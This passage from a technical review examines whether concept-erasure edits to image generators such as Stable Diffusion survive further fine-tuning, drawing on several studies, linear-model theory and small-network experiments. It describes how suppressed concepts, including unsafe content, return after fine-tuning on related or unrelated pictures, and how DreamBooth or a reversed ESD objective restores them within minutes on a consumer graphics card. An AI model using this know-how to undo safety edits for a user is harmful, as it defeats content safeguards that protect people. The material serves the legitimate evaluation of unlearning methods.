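A model that never saw the concept in training would help separate information the edited model retained from information the test supplied. For picture completion, researchers could train a small generator on a collection without churches and give it the same half-finished churches as the edited model. Both models would need the same autoencoder, so that the same latents represent the same image in both. If the new model completed churches as often as the edited one, completion would not show that the edited model had retained anything.

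SAE-Audit needs a more careful version, because networks trained separately don't represent concepts along the same directions. Researchers could make two copies of a network trained without cats. They would train the first copy on cats and the second on an equal number of other pictures, then suppress cats in the first and add its "cat" direction to both. If cats appeared only in the first copy, that would be evidence that it had retained the concept. To check that directions still carry over between the copies, they could run the same test with an animal that both had learned.

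Neither study includes such a model in its main comparisons. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) comes close to this control. It uses synthetic data to create controlled problems, such as very rare concepts, and tests whether other methods can produce a concept when prompts fail and whether gaps in the training data can make a concept impossible to generate. Combining such controlled training with an ablation edit would show how much of a recovered concept comes from the probe.

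## Experiments that fine-tune the edited model

Researchers measure durability by training the edited model further, then counting how often the suppressed concept appears. Benchmarks still tend to omit this test. The nine metrics in the *eval-unlearn* benchmark (September 2026) cover erasure, resistance to deliberate evasion, image quality and retention, but not durability.

What a returning concept means depends on the training pictures. Suppose an edit has suppressed golf balls.

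| Training pictures | Example | What it means if golf balls return |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A dog | The weights still held the concept, and users can restore it by accident |
| Related | Golf clubs, tennis balls | The weights still held the concept, or the pictures taught part of it |
| The concept itself | Golf balls | The model can learn the concept, as a model that never had it might |

If an edited model draws golf balls after fine-tuning on photographs of a dog, the information about golf balls must already have been in its weights, because the photographs contain none. Fine-tuning on photographs of golf balls can't show this, since a working generator should learn from them whether or not it has ever drawn a golf ball.

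### Resurgence with seven methods

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues coined the term "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*, which they posted in October 2024 and later expanded to seven editing methods. Two of them, SDD and SHS, have not yet appeared in this report. SDD trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt. SHS, like SalUn, finds the weights with the most influence on the concept and retrains them.

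The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four tasks: suppressing 100 celebrities at once, the character Iron Man, three objects at once (cars, ships and birds), and several kinds of unsafe content. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on images that didn't contain the suppressed concepts, training all the weights for UCE and a LoRA for the other methods. They used automatic classifiers to measure how often the suppressed concepts were detected before and after fine-tuning.

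| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
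| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After fine-tuning, the celebrities that ESD had suppressed came back almost completely. The three objects that EraseDiff had removed from nearly every image also returned in nearly every image. With UCE, the rates for celebrities, Iron Man and objects hardly changed.

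Some of the small changes are little evidence of durability. UCE's rate for unsafe content rose by only two points, but it started at 64.9%, so the edit had suppressed little to begin with. The same applies to SalUn on objects and unsafe content. The Iron Man test used five prompts and a few seeds, so a rate of 10% represents only a few images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but only the celebrities clearly returned. Its object rate fell slightly, and the error ranges before and after fine-tuning overlap for Iron Man and unsafe content.

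On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers tested ESD, SDD and UCE on every task except objects. Celebrity detection rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE. Iron Man did not reappear with either method. Detection of unsafe content rose from 15.5% to 78.0% with ESD. With UCE, it again started high, at 65.2%, and rose to 71.5%.

#### How unrelated the pictures were

Suriyakumar and colleagues chose training pictures from the same domain as the suppressed concept, although they describe the pictures as unrelated. For the celebrity task, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, including portraits and official photos. These pictures could teach the model something about drawing famous faces in general, but not what a person who isn't in them looks like.

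The object task comes closer to the unrelated design. Its training set had five pictures each of eight subjects, such as trout, bees, roses and lobsters. After this fine-tuning, models edited with ESD and EraseDiff again generated the suppressed objects in about 99% of images. Forty pictures like these can't teach a network what a car looks like, so the result is strong evidence that both edits had left the concepts in the weights.

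The training pictures may have made the concept return more strongly than it would for an ordinary user. The researchers generated them with an image model that the paper doesn't specify. If it was the unedited Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning would have trained the edited model to imitate the original, which might undo an edit faster than training on photographs would. Repeating the test with photographs would settle this.

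#### Steps, pictures and trained weights

Resurgence can begin early in fine-tuning. In a test where MACE had suppressed ten celebrities, the detection rate was 12% after 20 training steps on 250 pictures, and 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 pictures. The rate increased with more steps and with more pictures.

Suppressing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods. ESD's 95% for celebrities was measured after removing 100 people at once, so it comes from an especially demanding case.

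Resurgence depends on which weights are edited and which are later fine-tuned. After a UCE edit, training a LoRA produced no resurgence, and training all the weights or only the cross-attention layers produced very little (at most 0.4%). UCE did well in the table even though it was tested with full fine-tuning and most of the other methods only with a LoRA. For ESD, the researchers compared editing the cross-attention weights, editing all the others, and editing everything. Editing the cross-attention weights did most to prevent resurgence, and editing the rest as well helped only slightly more.

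Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE lasts because it maps the target's name directly to a more general concept, whereas MACE relies partly on trained add-ons, which may be easier to undo. They also analyse a linear model in which any overlap between the new training and the suppressed concept causes some resurgence.

#### Suppressed objects in answer to other prompts

After fine-tuning, a suppressed object sometimes appeared when the prompt named something else. In one example, a model edited to suppress cars generated a car for "a photo of an airplane". The researchers call this incidental resurgence and counted how often it happened in 2,000 prompts for retained objects. They included only prompts for which the edited model had not generated a suppressed object before fine-tuning.

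SDD with five suppressed objects had the highest rate, at 0.77%, or about 15 prompts. MACE reached 0.40% and UCE 0.37%. ESD's rate was at most 0.02%, and SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had rates of zero.

These rates are too low to interpret without a comparison. An unedited model might also put a car beside a runway in a few pictures out of 2,000, and the classifier makes mistakes. The researchers also don't report how often the opposite happened, with a suppressed object appearing before fine-tuning but not afterwards. If both changes were equally common, the results would show only that fine-tuning alters individual images.

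### Four photographs of a dog

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, ran a test much closer to what an ordinary user does. They suppressed one class of object, guns, and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog so that it could draw that particular dog. They used LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, which are all common techniques. DreamBooth uses a few pictures to tie a subject to a rare word, and Custom Diffusion makes localised changes to link a new subject to a word.

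The table shows how often the suppressed object still appeared. The Co-Erasing method defines the target with pictures as well as text.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% |

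Fine-tuning on pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw a gun, so the clear increases for ESD and Co-Erasing show that these edits had left much of the concept in the model. All the rates are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test cases. A change from 8% to 10% would then be one case, so most of the differences for UCE, SPM and Forget-Me-Not could be due to chance.

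The concept returned far less often than the objects did in *Unstable Unlearning*. With ESD, the rate rose to 24% at most, compared with 99% in that paper. *Unstable Unlearning* used ten times as many pictures, covering eight subjects instead of one, and suppressed three objects at once. Its rates may therefore be nearer the upper end of what users would see after adding one subject.

Li, Xiong and colleagues also looked at which parts of the network changed. Each attention layer has several smaller units, called heads, that work in parallel. The researchers first fine-tuned the original model on various subjects and identified heads whose output hardly changed. They then fine-tuned edited models and found that the output of these heads was closer to the original model's than other heads' output was. They interpret this as the heads drifting back towards their original state. The comparison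 uses distances after fine-tuning, so the edit may also have hardly changed these heads in the first place.

### From piano keyboards to golf clubs

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, studied whether fine-tuning on pictures of related concepts brings a suppressed concept back. For each suppressed concept, they had GPT-4o list ten others of varying similarity to it. For golf balls, the list ran from golf clubs and golf tees through tennis balls and frisbees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 3, then fine-tuned an edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one concept after another, making eight passes through each set.

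Pictures of golf tees often include a golf ball, so the researchers prompted the generator to leave golf balls out and used a classifier to discard pictures that still contained one. This makes it less likely that the edited model learned the suppressed concept from the training set. The pictures also came from a different model, which avoids training the edited model on the original model's output.

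After training, the researchers generated 100 images from 20 prompts and used separate classifiers to check for each concept. The arrows in the table go from the rate before fine-tuning to the rate after fine-tuning on all ten related concepts. Receler is a method that inserts small trained adapters into the generator.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh's style | Brad Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
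| No edit | 98% | 100% | 98% | 68% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 18% → 100% | 8% → 44% | 3% → 54% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | – | 15% → 70% | – |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | 28% → 49% | – | 4% → 33% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 0% → 5% | 31% → 53% | 4% → 24% |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 22% | 0% → 13% | – |

ESD was the least durable method, followed by MACE and then UCE, the same order as in the celebrity task of *Unstable Unlearning*. However, UCE looks less secure here, because it only partly suppressed Van Gogh's style before fine-tuning, and Brad Pitt returned in about a quarter of images afterwards. *Unstable Unlearning* reports almost no return of celebrities when UCE models were fine-tuned, so UCE's durability evidently depends on the person, the training or the classifier.

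The researchers also measured the "revival point", the number of training concepts after which suppression has failed. They counted suppression as failed when the classifier found the concept in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the unedited model's. For golf balls, SalUn reached the revival point after three concepts and ESD after four, while UCE, MACE and Receler never reached it.

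A concept can return in many images without meeting the CLIP condition for revival. After the models were trained on all ten concepts, the classifier detected explicit content in 70% of images from the MACE model, up from 16%, and in 61% from the Receler model, up from 0%. Neither model counts as having revived the concept, because the CLIP scores stayed too low, so the detection rates are more useful here than the revival points.

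The order of training is also unclear. *The Illusion of Unlearning* says in one place that training started with the concept least similar to the target, and in another that the concepts increased in distance from it, which would put the most similar first. The return of golf balls after four concepts is good evidence that unrelated training can restore them if piano keyboards and yoga mats came first, but if golf clubs and tees did, related pictures may have taught the model part of the scene.

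In either order, similarity also changes along with the total amount of training, so a rise between the fourth and the tenth concept could come from the later concepts or from more steps. To address this, George and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the edited model on each concept and counted the passes needed to reach the CLIP threshold, up to a limit of 91.

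*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises the study as showing that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts consistently revives erased content for every method tested. For golf balls, this is true only if any increase counts as revival. Receler's increase was four images in a hundred, compared with 54 for ESD.

### Durable suppression of a concept the model still has

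UCE is the most durable method in *Unstable Unlearning* and does comparatively well in the other two studies. But when Lu and colleagues gave edited models partly denoised images to complete, the UCE model produced the suppressed concept most often.

ESD shows a similar pattern. Editing only cross-attention seems to leave more of the concept in the model than editing the other layers, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that it prevented resurgence better.

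How much of a concept remains is therefore separate from how easily it returns. One possible explanation is that UCE redirects the concept's name and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training on trout or dogs would then do little to change how the model responds to the word "car", so the redirection would persist. That would protect an owner against accidental resurgence, but not against someone who trains the model on captioned pictures of cars.

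### Training on the suppressed concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE to remove ten object classes and five artists' styles, one at a time, and then trained the models to produce each concept again.

They fine-tuned the edited model in two ways. In the first, they used DreamBooth to train for 500 steps on a small set of pictures of the target. In the second, they trained for about 200 steps on a reversed ESD objective, which steers the model towards the concept instead of away from it. They then used a classifier to measure how often the objects appeared, averaged over the ten classes.

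| Edit | Unedited model | After the edit | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 59.0% for UCE after reversed ESD, but the results for the ten classes average 48.8%.)

Reversed ESD fully undid the ESD edit. UCE, which had held up well against training on other pictures, lost much of its effect with both approaches. Results also differed greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. DreamBooth training of the UCE-edited model raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5% but lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%. Training on a few pictures of an object can evidently also disturb how the model draws it.

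Restoring the cassette player concept took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD on a single consumer graphics card, so the training takes little compute. However, cassette players are again a poor test, because the classifier recognised only 6.75% of those the unedited model generated.

The style results are harder to use. Fine-tuning the ESD-edited model with DreamBooth raised the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model. Images and captions rarely score near that high, so either the measurement differed or there was an error. Two of the published UCE averages also don't match the five artists' scores.

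Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. Their DreamBooth results show that someone with pictures of a concept can quickly restore it, but they can't establish how much of it, if any, the edit left behind, because the training pictures supply the concept. Reversed ESD may have the same problem. In the paper's notation, its training target appears to come from the unedited model, which would then supply the concept to the edited one.

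### Relearning compared with learning for the first time

Like the tests inside the edited model, these experiments need a control model that never knew the concept. If that model learns the concept from the same pictures as fast as the edited model does, relearning is not evidence that the edit left anything behind. Liu and Zhang had no such control, and no published experiment seems to have compared relearning speed this way for image generators.

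The closest evidence comes from *Opt-In Art* by Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), who trained a generator from scratch on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other artwork. A manual check of 10,000 of the remaining images found about 70 with some kind of art, such as sculptures or logos, but no paintings. The text encoder had been trained only on text, not images.

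The researchers then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings. When people compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the new model's imitation of the style. When applying a style to an existing picture, the new model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of LoRA.

A model with almost no exposure to art can therefore learn a painter's style from a few dozen examples. If an edited model draws in Van Gogh's style after training on his paintings, it may have learned the style from those paintings alone. Ren and colleagues did not test an edited model or compare learning speeds, so an edited model might still learn the style faster than a model with almost no exposure to art.

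Their result also affects how much resistance to relearning people can reasonably expect from an edit. Li, Xiong and colleagues list the lack of general guarantees against deliberate relearning as an unsolved limitation of existing edits. But even a model that had never been able to draw golf balls could learn to from pictures of them, so an edit that prevented this would have to make the model resist ordinary training. A more realistic standard is that the edited model should relearn golf balls no faster than a model that had never drawn them would learn to.

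#### Measuring the head start

Let $N_{\text{edited}}$ be the number of training steps the edited model needs to reach a chosen detection rate, and $N_{\text{new}}$ the number needed by a comparable model that never had the concept. The head start is

$$H=1-\frac{N_{\text{edited}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

If the edited model needs 100 steps to draw golf balls in half of its images and the new model needs 400, then $H=0.75$, and what the edit left behind saves three-quarters of the training steps. If both need 400 steps, $H=0$. A negative value would mean that the edit made the concept harder to learn than it is for a model that has never seen it.

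Both models need the same pictures, captions and training settings, and both should start with a detection rate near zero. If the starting rate is high, a weak edit would look like fast relearning. In Liu and Zhang's experiment, for example, the detection rate for golf balls after the UCE edit was 68.5% before any further training, already above the 50% mark.

Training a second generator on data without golf balls takes a lot of compute. Researchers could instead teach the edited model an object it has never seen, such as a recently designed toy, and compare the number of training steps with the number needed to relearn golf balls. This control is less exact because some objects are harder to learn than others, but testing several new objects would show how much the difficulty varies.

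The training algorithm can also change the result. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes judging edits by how long a model takes to relearn what it lost, and introduces a method meant to lengthen this delay under plain gradient descent. When the researchers retrained edited copies of Stable Diffusion with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, models edited with the new method relearned about as readily as those edited with existing methods. An edit can therefore seem durable under one algorithm but offer no advantage under the one most users choose. The comparison also does not show whether having once known the concept helped the models relearn it, because it included no model that had never known it.

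### What happens to deleted weights

Researchers who prune a model know exactly which weights they removed. If fine-tuning brings the concept back, they can check whether those weights have become nonzero again or other parts of the network now produce the concept.

Li, Liu and colleagues, who developed the editing method modelled on brain localisation, trained LoRAs on pictures in Van Gogh's style for several edited models. Within 100 steps, the style returned in the models edited with ESD, SPM and UCE and in the one pruned with ConceptPrune. Some of these edits had been weak from the start. In the main test, a detector had still found the style in 56.5% of UCE's images, 46.5% of SPM's, 25.5% of ConceptPrune's and 10% of ESD's.

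AdvUnlearn, which retrains part of the text encoder, held up better. After the same kind of training, the style was still absent from 72.5% of its images, compared with 92% in the main test.

LoRA leaves the stored weights frozen, so the weights that ConceptPrune had set to zero stayed at zero, and new parameters brought Van Gogh's style back. These parameters may still have replaced the pruned connections, because a layer with a LoRA uses the sum $W+BD$. If the LoRA covers the pruned matrix, $BD$ can supply a value where $W$ has a zero. It is also unclear from this test whether the pruned model still held any of the style, because the training pictures showed that style.

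Full fine-tuning could give a clearer answer. It can change a deleted weight from zero unless the training program blocks changes to that weight. ConceptPrune also leaves the neurons in place and cuts only some of their outgoing connections, so a neuron that responded to parachutes may still do so. During training, the size of the update to a connection depends partly on how active its neuron is. Training on pictures of parachutes could therefore rebuild the deleted connections, while training on pictures of dogs might hardly affect them.

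To find out how a pruned concept returns, researchers could prune parachutes from a model, fine-tune all its weights until parachutes reappear, and then set the pruned weights back to zero. If the parachutes disappear again, the old connections had regrown, and if they remain, other weights are now producing them. As a control, the researchers should set the same weights to zero in an unpruned model that has had the same fine-tuning. No one seems to have published such an experiment on an image generator.

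*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes experiments that pruned the neurons for a concept, such as place names, from small language models and then retrained the models. The concept reappeared in other neurons, mostly ones that had already represented something similar. If parachutes were removed from an image generator, the neurons for hot-air balloons or kites might come to represent parachutes in the same way. A map of the units that produced a concept before an edit might then be of little use for finding the units that produce it after it returns.

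## Theory and small models of why a concept returns

Training on photographs of trout can make an image generator produce cars again after that concept has been removed. The reason is not obvious, since the photographs don't show what a car looks like. Researchers have looked for it in much simpler models. In a denoiser made of a single matrix, a formula gives the effect of every training step. In a small two-layer network, researchers can tell directly from the weights what the network has learned.

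### A denoiser made of one matrix

Suriyakumar and colleagues support their fine-tuning experiments with an analysis of a linear diffusion model. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the model predicts the noise by multiplying the mixture by a matrix $W$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal L(W)=\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx_t-\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

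The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains, and $\mathcal L$ is the average squared error of the prediction. The suppressed concept is a subspace $C$, a set of directions along which pictures can vary. The projection $P_C$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $C$. Suriyakumar and colleagues count an edit as successful if $P_CW=0$, so that the weights are zero on $C$.

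Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient $\nabla\mathcal L$, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Let $S$ be the subspace that the fine-tuning gradients span. The preprint of the paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, gives one bound for the gradient on $C$ and another for the resulting update $\Delta W$:

$$\lVert P_C\nabla\mathcal L\rVert\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert\ge\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)}$$

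Here $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$ and is meant to measure how much $S$ and $C$ overlap. $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along any direction in $C$. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap between the fine-tuning gradients and $C$ is enough to bring the concept back. They add that directions with little variance are especially sensitive, because a small $\lambda$ makes the second bound larger.

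### What the bounds establish

The overlap term $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$, is almost always zero, because it is positive only if $S$ and $C$ both fill the whole space. The matrix maps every direction orthogonal to $S$ to zero, and if $S$ is the whole space, it maps every direction orthogonal to $C$ to zero. When $\gamma=0$, the bounds guarantee only that a length is not negative. Considering only directions inside $S$ would help little, since $\gamma$ would still be zero whenever $S$ had more dimensions than $C$.

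The exact gradient is easy to compute. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the fine-tuning pictures (their variance along every direction) and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$\nabla\mathcal L=2\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I\big),\qquad \Sigma_t=\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)I$$

Setting $P_CW=0$ removes the first term and leaves

$$P_C\nabla\mathcal L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_C$$

The gradient depends on the training images only through $\Sigma$, which has dropped out, so the gradient on $C$ is the same for photographs of trout, photographs of cars and blank images. It comes from the noise, which training adds in every direction. A model with zero weights on $C$ predicts no noise there, and any further training corrects that error. The paper's proof contains this value of the gradient for a single direction in $C$, before the overlap term enters.

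The second bound is also twice what its lemma supports, because the paper drops a factor of two when it combines the lemma with the first bound. The lemma is stated for any update within $C$, but its proof uses the step size that lowers the error most, and a smaller learning rate can make the update arbitrarily small.

### One direction worked through

Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, solved the same kind of model independently. Without the penalty on large weights that they also consider, the best weight along a direction in which the training pictures have variance $\lambda$ is

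$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha=0.5$ and the original training pictures had variance 1 along some direction, the original weight is 0.71. The edit sets it to 0. If the fine-tuning pictures don't vary along this direction at all, the best weight is $0.71/0.5=1.41$.

These weights determine the estimate of the clean picture, which is the noisy picture minus the predicted noise, rescaled. Along this direction, the estimate is $(1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,w)\,x_t/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

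| Weight | Estimate when the noisy value is 1 | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (after the edit) | 1.41 | All the noise stays in |
| 0.71 (original model) | 0.71 | The model removes the expected share of noise |
| 1.41 (target of the fine-tuning) | 0 | The model draws no variation along this direction |

At the edited weight of 0, the gradient is −1.41, so the weight grows even though the fine-tuning pictures have no overlap with the concept. But it grows towards 1.41, where the model draws nothing along this direction. On the way it passes its original value of 0.71, and stopping training at that moment would restore the original behaviour at this noise level. The timing would be a coincidence, and at other noise levels the weight passes its original value after a different amount of training.

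The example also shows that a weight of 0 is a poor description of a suppressed concept, since it leaves the picture noisy. A model that has really stopped drawing variation along $C$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ there, or 1.41 in the example. Starting from that weight, the gradient becomes

$$P_C\nabla\mathcal L=\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\,P_C\Sigma$$

The result now depends on how much the fine-tuning pictures vary along $C$. If they don't vary along $C$, the gradient is zero and the suppression holds. If their variance along $C$ is 0.1, the weight falls to 1.29, and if it is 1, the weight returns to 0.71. The claim about overlap therefore still holds in a modified form, where the overlap is between $C$ and the variation in the fine-tuning pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention a term of this kind, $P_CW\Sigma$, as an extra contribution when the weights on $C$ are not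 zero.

Even in this form, the linear model doesn't explain how an old concept could come back from memory. Merger and Goldt show that its training error has a single minimum, which depends only on the training pictures. If the fine-tuning pictures have variance 0.1, a fully trained model reproduces that variance, whatever it drew before the edit. Merger and Goldt also start an untrained model with weights of 0, so an edited model with zero weights on $C$ gains nothing from its earlier training when it learns there again. A single matrix therefore can't explain why cars return after training on trout.

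Low-variance directions are sensitive in that they allow a larger change, but they take longer to complete it. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) and Merger and Goldt both find that linear denoisers learn high-variance directions faster. In the example, the weight takes twice as long to get halfway from 0 to 1.41 as it would to get halfway from 0 to 0.71.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real generators. Merger and Goldt compared linear models with U-Nets trained on collections of small photographs and found that they behaved similarly over much of the range of noise levels and directions. The largest differences came at low noise, along the directions in which pictures vary most. Those directions often capture broad features such as background colour or the placement of shadows, so none of them is likely to correspond to "car". The linear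 model also has no prompt, so it can't represent an edit that redirects a word, as UCE does. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models.

### Overlap between the edited and the retrained weights

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* attributes a concept's return to which weights the edit changed. In its tests, Van Gogh's style returned after an ESD-u edit but not after an ESD-x edit. ESD-u changes weights outside cross-attention. Ordinary fine-tuning also updates these weights, so it can reverse the edit directly. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, where the paper argues that restoring the link between a word and its picture takes more specific training.

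This fits the finding of Suriyakumar and colleagues that ESD lasts longer when it edits cross-attention. But retraining the edited weights doesn't always undo the edit. UCE's edits held up even when the same researchers fine-tuned only the layers that UCE changes, so how an edit changes the weights must matter too.

The same paper reports that golf balls returned after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, sooner than Van Gogh's style did. It suggests that objects are stored in fewer weights than styles, so fewer weights have to change. This explanation is a conjecture, and the comparison involves only one object and one style.

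### Reading a concept from the weights

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which the weights that make up each concept can be listed, which no one can do for a concept such as a golf ball in an image generator. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and must determine whether they satisfy a formula. A typical formula has 16 variables in four clauses of four, and each clause represents a concept. The formula is satisfied if all the variables in at least one clause are true.

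Combinatorial interpretability is a 2025 framework for identifying the clauses from the first layer's weights. The layer's "positive" neurons have large weights on the variables of one or more clauses and push the answer towards yes. Its "negative" neurons push the answer towards no when stray variables are true. A researcher can find out what a neuron encodes about a clause by looking at the neuron's weights on that clause's variables, which are a list of four numbers in this example.

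Kodama and colleagues suppressed a target clause using gradient ascent, Task Vector and distillation. The first two methods work as they do on image generators. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the original on data without the target. They tuned the settings on one type of formula so that the edited network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

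They then compared each neuron's weights before and after the edit using cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. After gradient ascent or Task Vector, the average distance was at most 0.02, so the weights that encode the clause had hardly changed direction even though the networks had stopped recognising it. After distillation, the distance was about 1.

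The second figure is weak evidence that distillation leaves the clause out. A distilled network starts from random weights, so its neurons would differ from the original's even if it had learned every clause. The difficulty of bringing the clause back is better evidence.

### How fast each edit comes undone

Kodama and colleagues then trained the edited networks for up to 60 rounds and recorded how many rounds each took to recognise the target clause in at least 80% of the cases that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of rounds and, where some runs failed, the share that succeeded.

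| Method | Trained on the target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses, no shared variables | Trained on other clauses, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (46% of runs) | 25 (83%) |
| Task Vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never | 59 (6%) |

(The first three columns come from formulas whose clauses have no variables in common.)

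Networks edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector often recovered the target without seeing any cases of it, the same effect, on a small scale, that *The Illusion of Unlearning* found in image generators. Recovery was faster and more frequent when the clauses shared variables. This supports the overlap idea better than the linear model's bounds do, although some runs recovered without shared variables. Even in those runs, the training data were somewhat related to the target, because every case contained extra true variables as distractions, and some of these would have belonged to the target clause. Similarly, a photograph of a golf course with no ball in it still shows the grass that would surround one.

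The distilled networks can also serve as a rough control for a model that never learned the concept, which experiments on image generators lack. When trained on the target alone, they needed 17 rounds, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after Task Vector. The head start is therefore $1-7/17=0.59$ for gradient ascent and 0.41 for Task Vector. The control is imperfect because a distilled network learns from the original's outputs, which may contain traces of the target clause.

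The experiment calls for caution because its measure of recovery counts only correct yes answers, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to anything would also pass. Kodama and colleagues measured false alarms but left them out of the recovery results. A second reason for caution is the strange finding that distilled networks learned the target clause from data on that clause alone but not from data on all clauses. The researchers suggest that the new encoding has little room for another clause. Or 60 rounds may have been too few, since the learning rate for recovery was one-fiftieth of the rate for distillation.

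Gradient ascent also gave different results in image generators, where it came closest to removing a concept in tests of avoidance and removal but did a lot of damage to unrelated concepts. The small-network experiments used settings that protected the other clauses, which may be why the target's encoding survived.

### Does training retrace the edit?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery from unrelated training. An edit might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it, or the training might specifically push the weights back to where they were. To choose between these, they took each neuron's weights on a clause and computed $d_0$, the difference between the original and the edited network, and $d_f$, the change during fine-tuning. They then measured

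$$\text{parallel fraction}=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

where $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of $d_f$ that lies along the same line as $d_0$. For clauses of four variables, changes in random directions would give about 0.42 on average. After Task Vector edits and training on other clauses, the average for target clauses was between 0.99 and 1.00. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding.

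The figures rule out random drift, but they don't establish reversal, because the parallel fraction is based on a length, which has no sign. If the edit lowered four weights by 0.2 each, fine-tuning would have a parallel fraction of 1 whether it raised them all by 0.1 or lowered them all by another 0.1. Clauses that the edit was meant to leave alone also scored between 0.96 and 0.99, probably because the variables in a clause are interchangeable, so training tends to move their weights up or down together, whatever the cause.

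Gradient ascent gives somewhat better evidence. When clauses shared variables and training used only the other clauses, the parallel fraction was 0.98 for the target and about 0.8 for the rest, so the target's weights followed the line of the edit more closely than the other weights did. Reporting the sign of the movement would show whether they moved back along that line.

### From small networks to image generators

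Outside image generators, the strongest evidence that networks keep hidden knowledge of what they were made to forget comes from larger image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100%. A network trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered knowledge must have come from what the other classifiers had kept.

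Together with the two-layer results, this makes it credible that unrelated training can revive knowledge an edit has only hidden. The outputs of image generators show the same pattern, but a shared mechanism is still conjecture. The small networks give only a yes-or-no output, have no prompt and store each concept in a few known weights, whereas a generator can stop producing a concept merely because a word in the prompt no longer leads to it.

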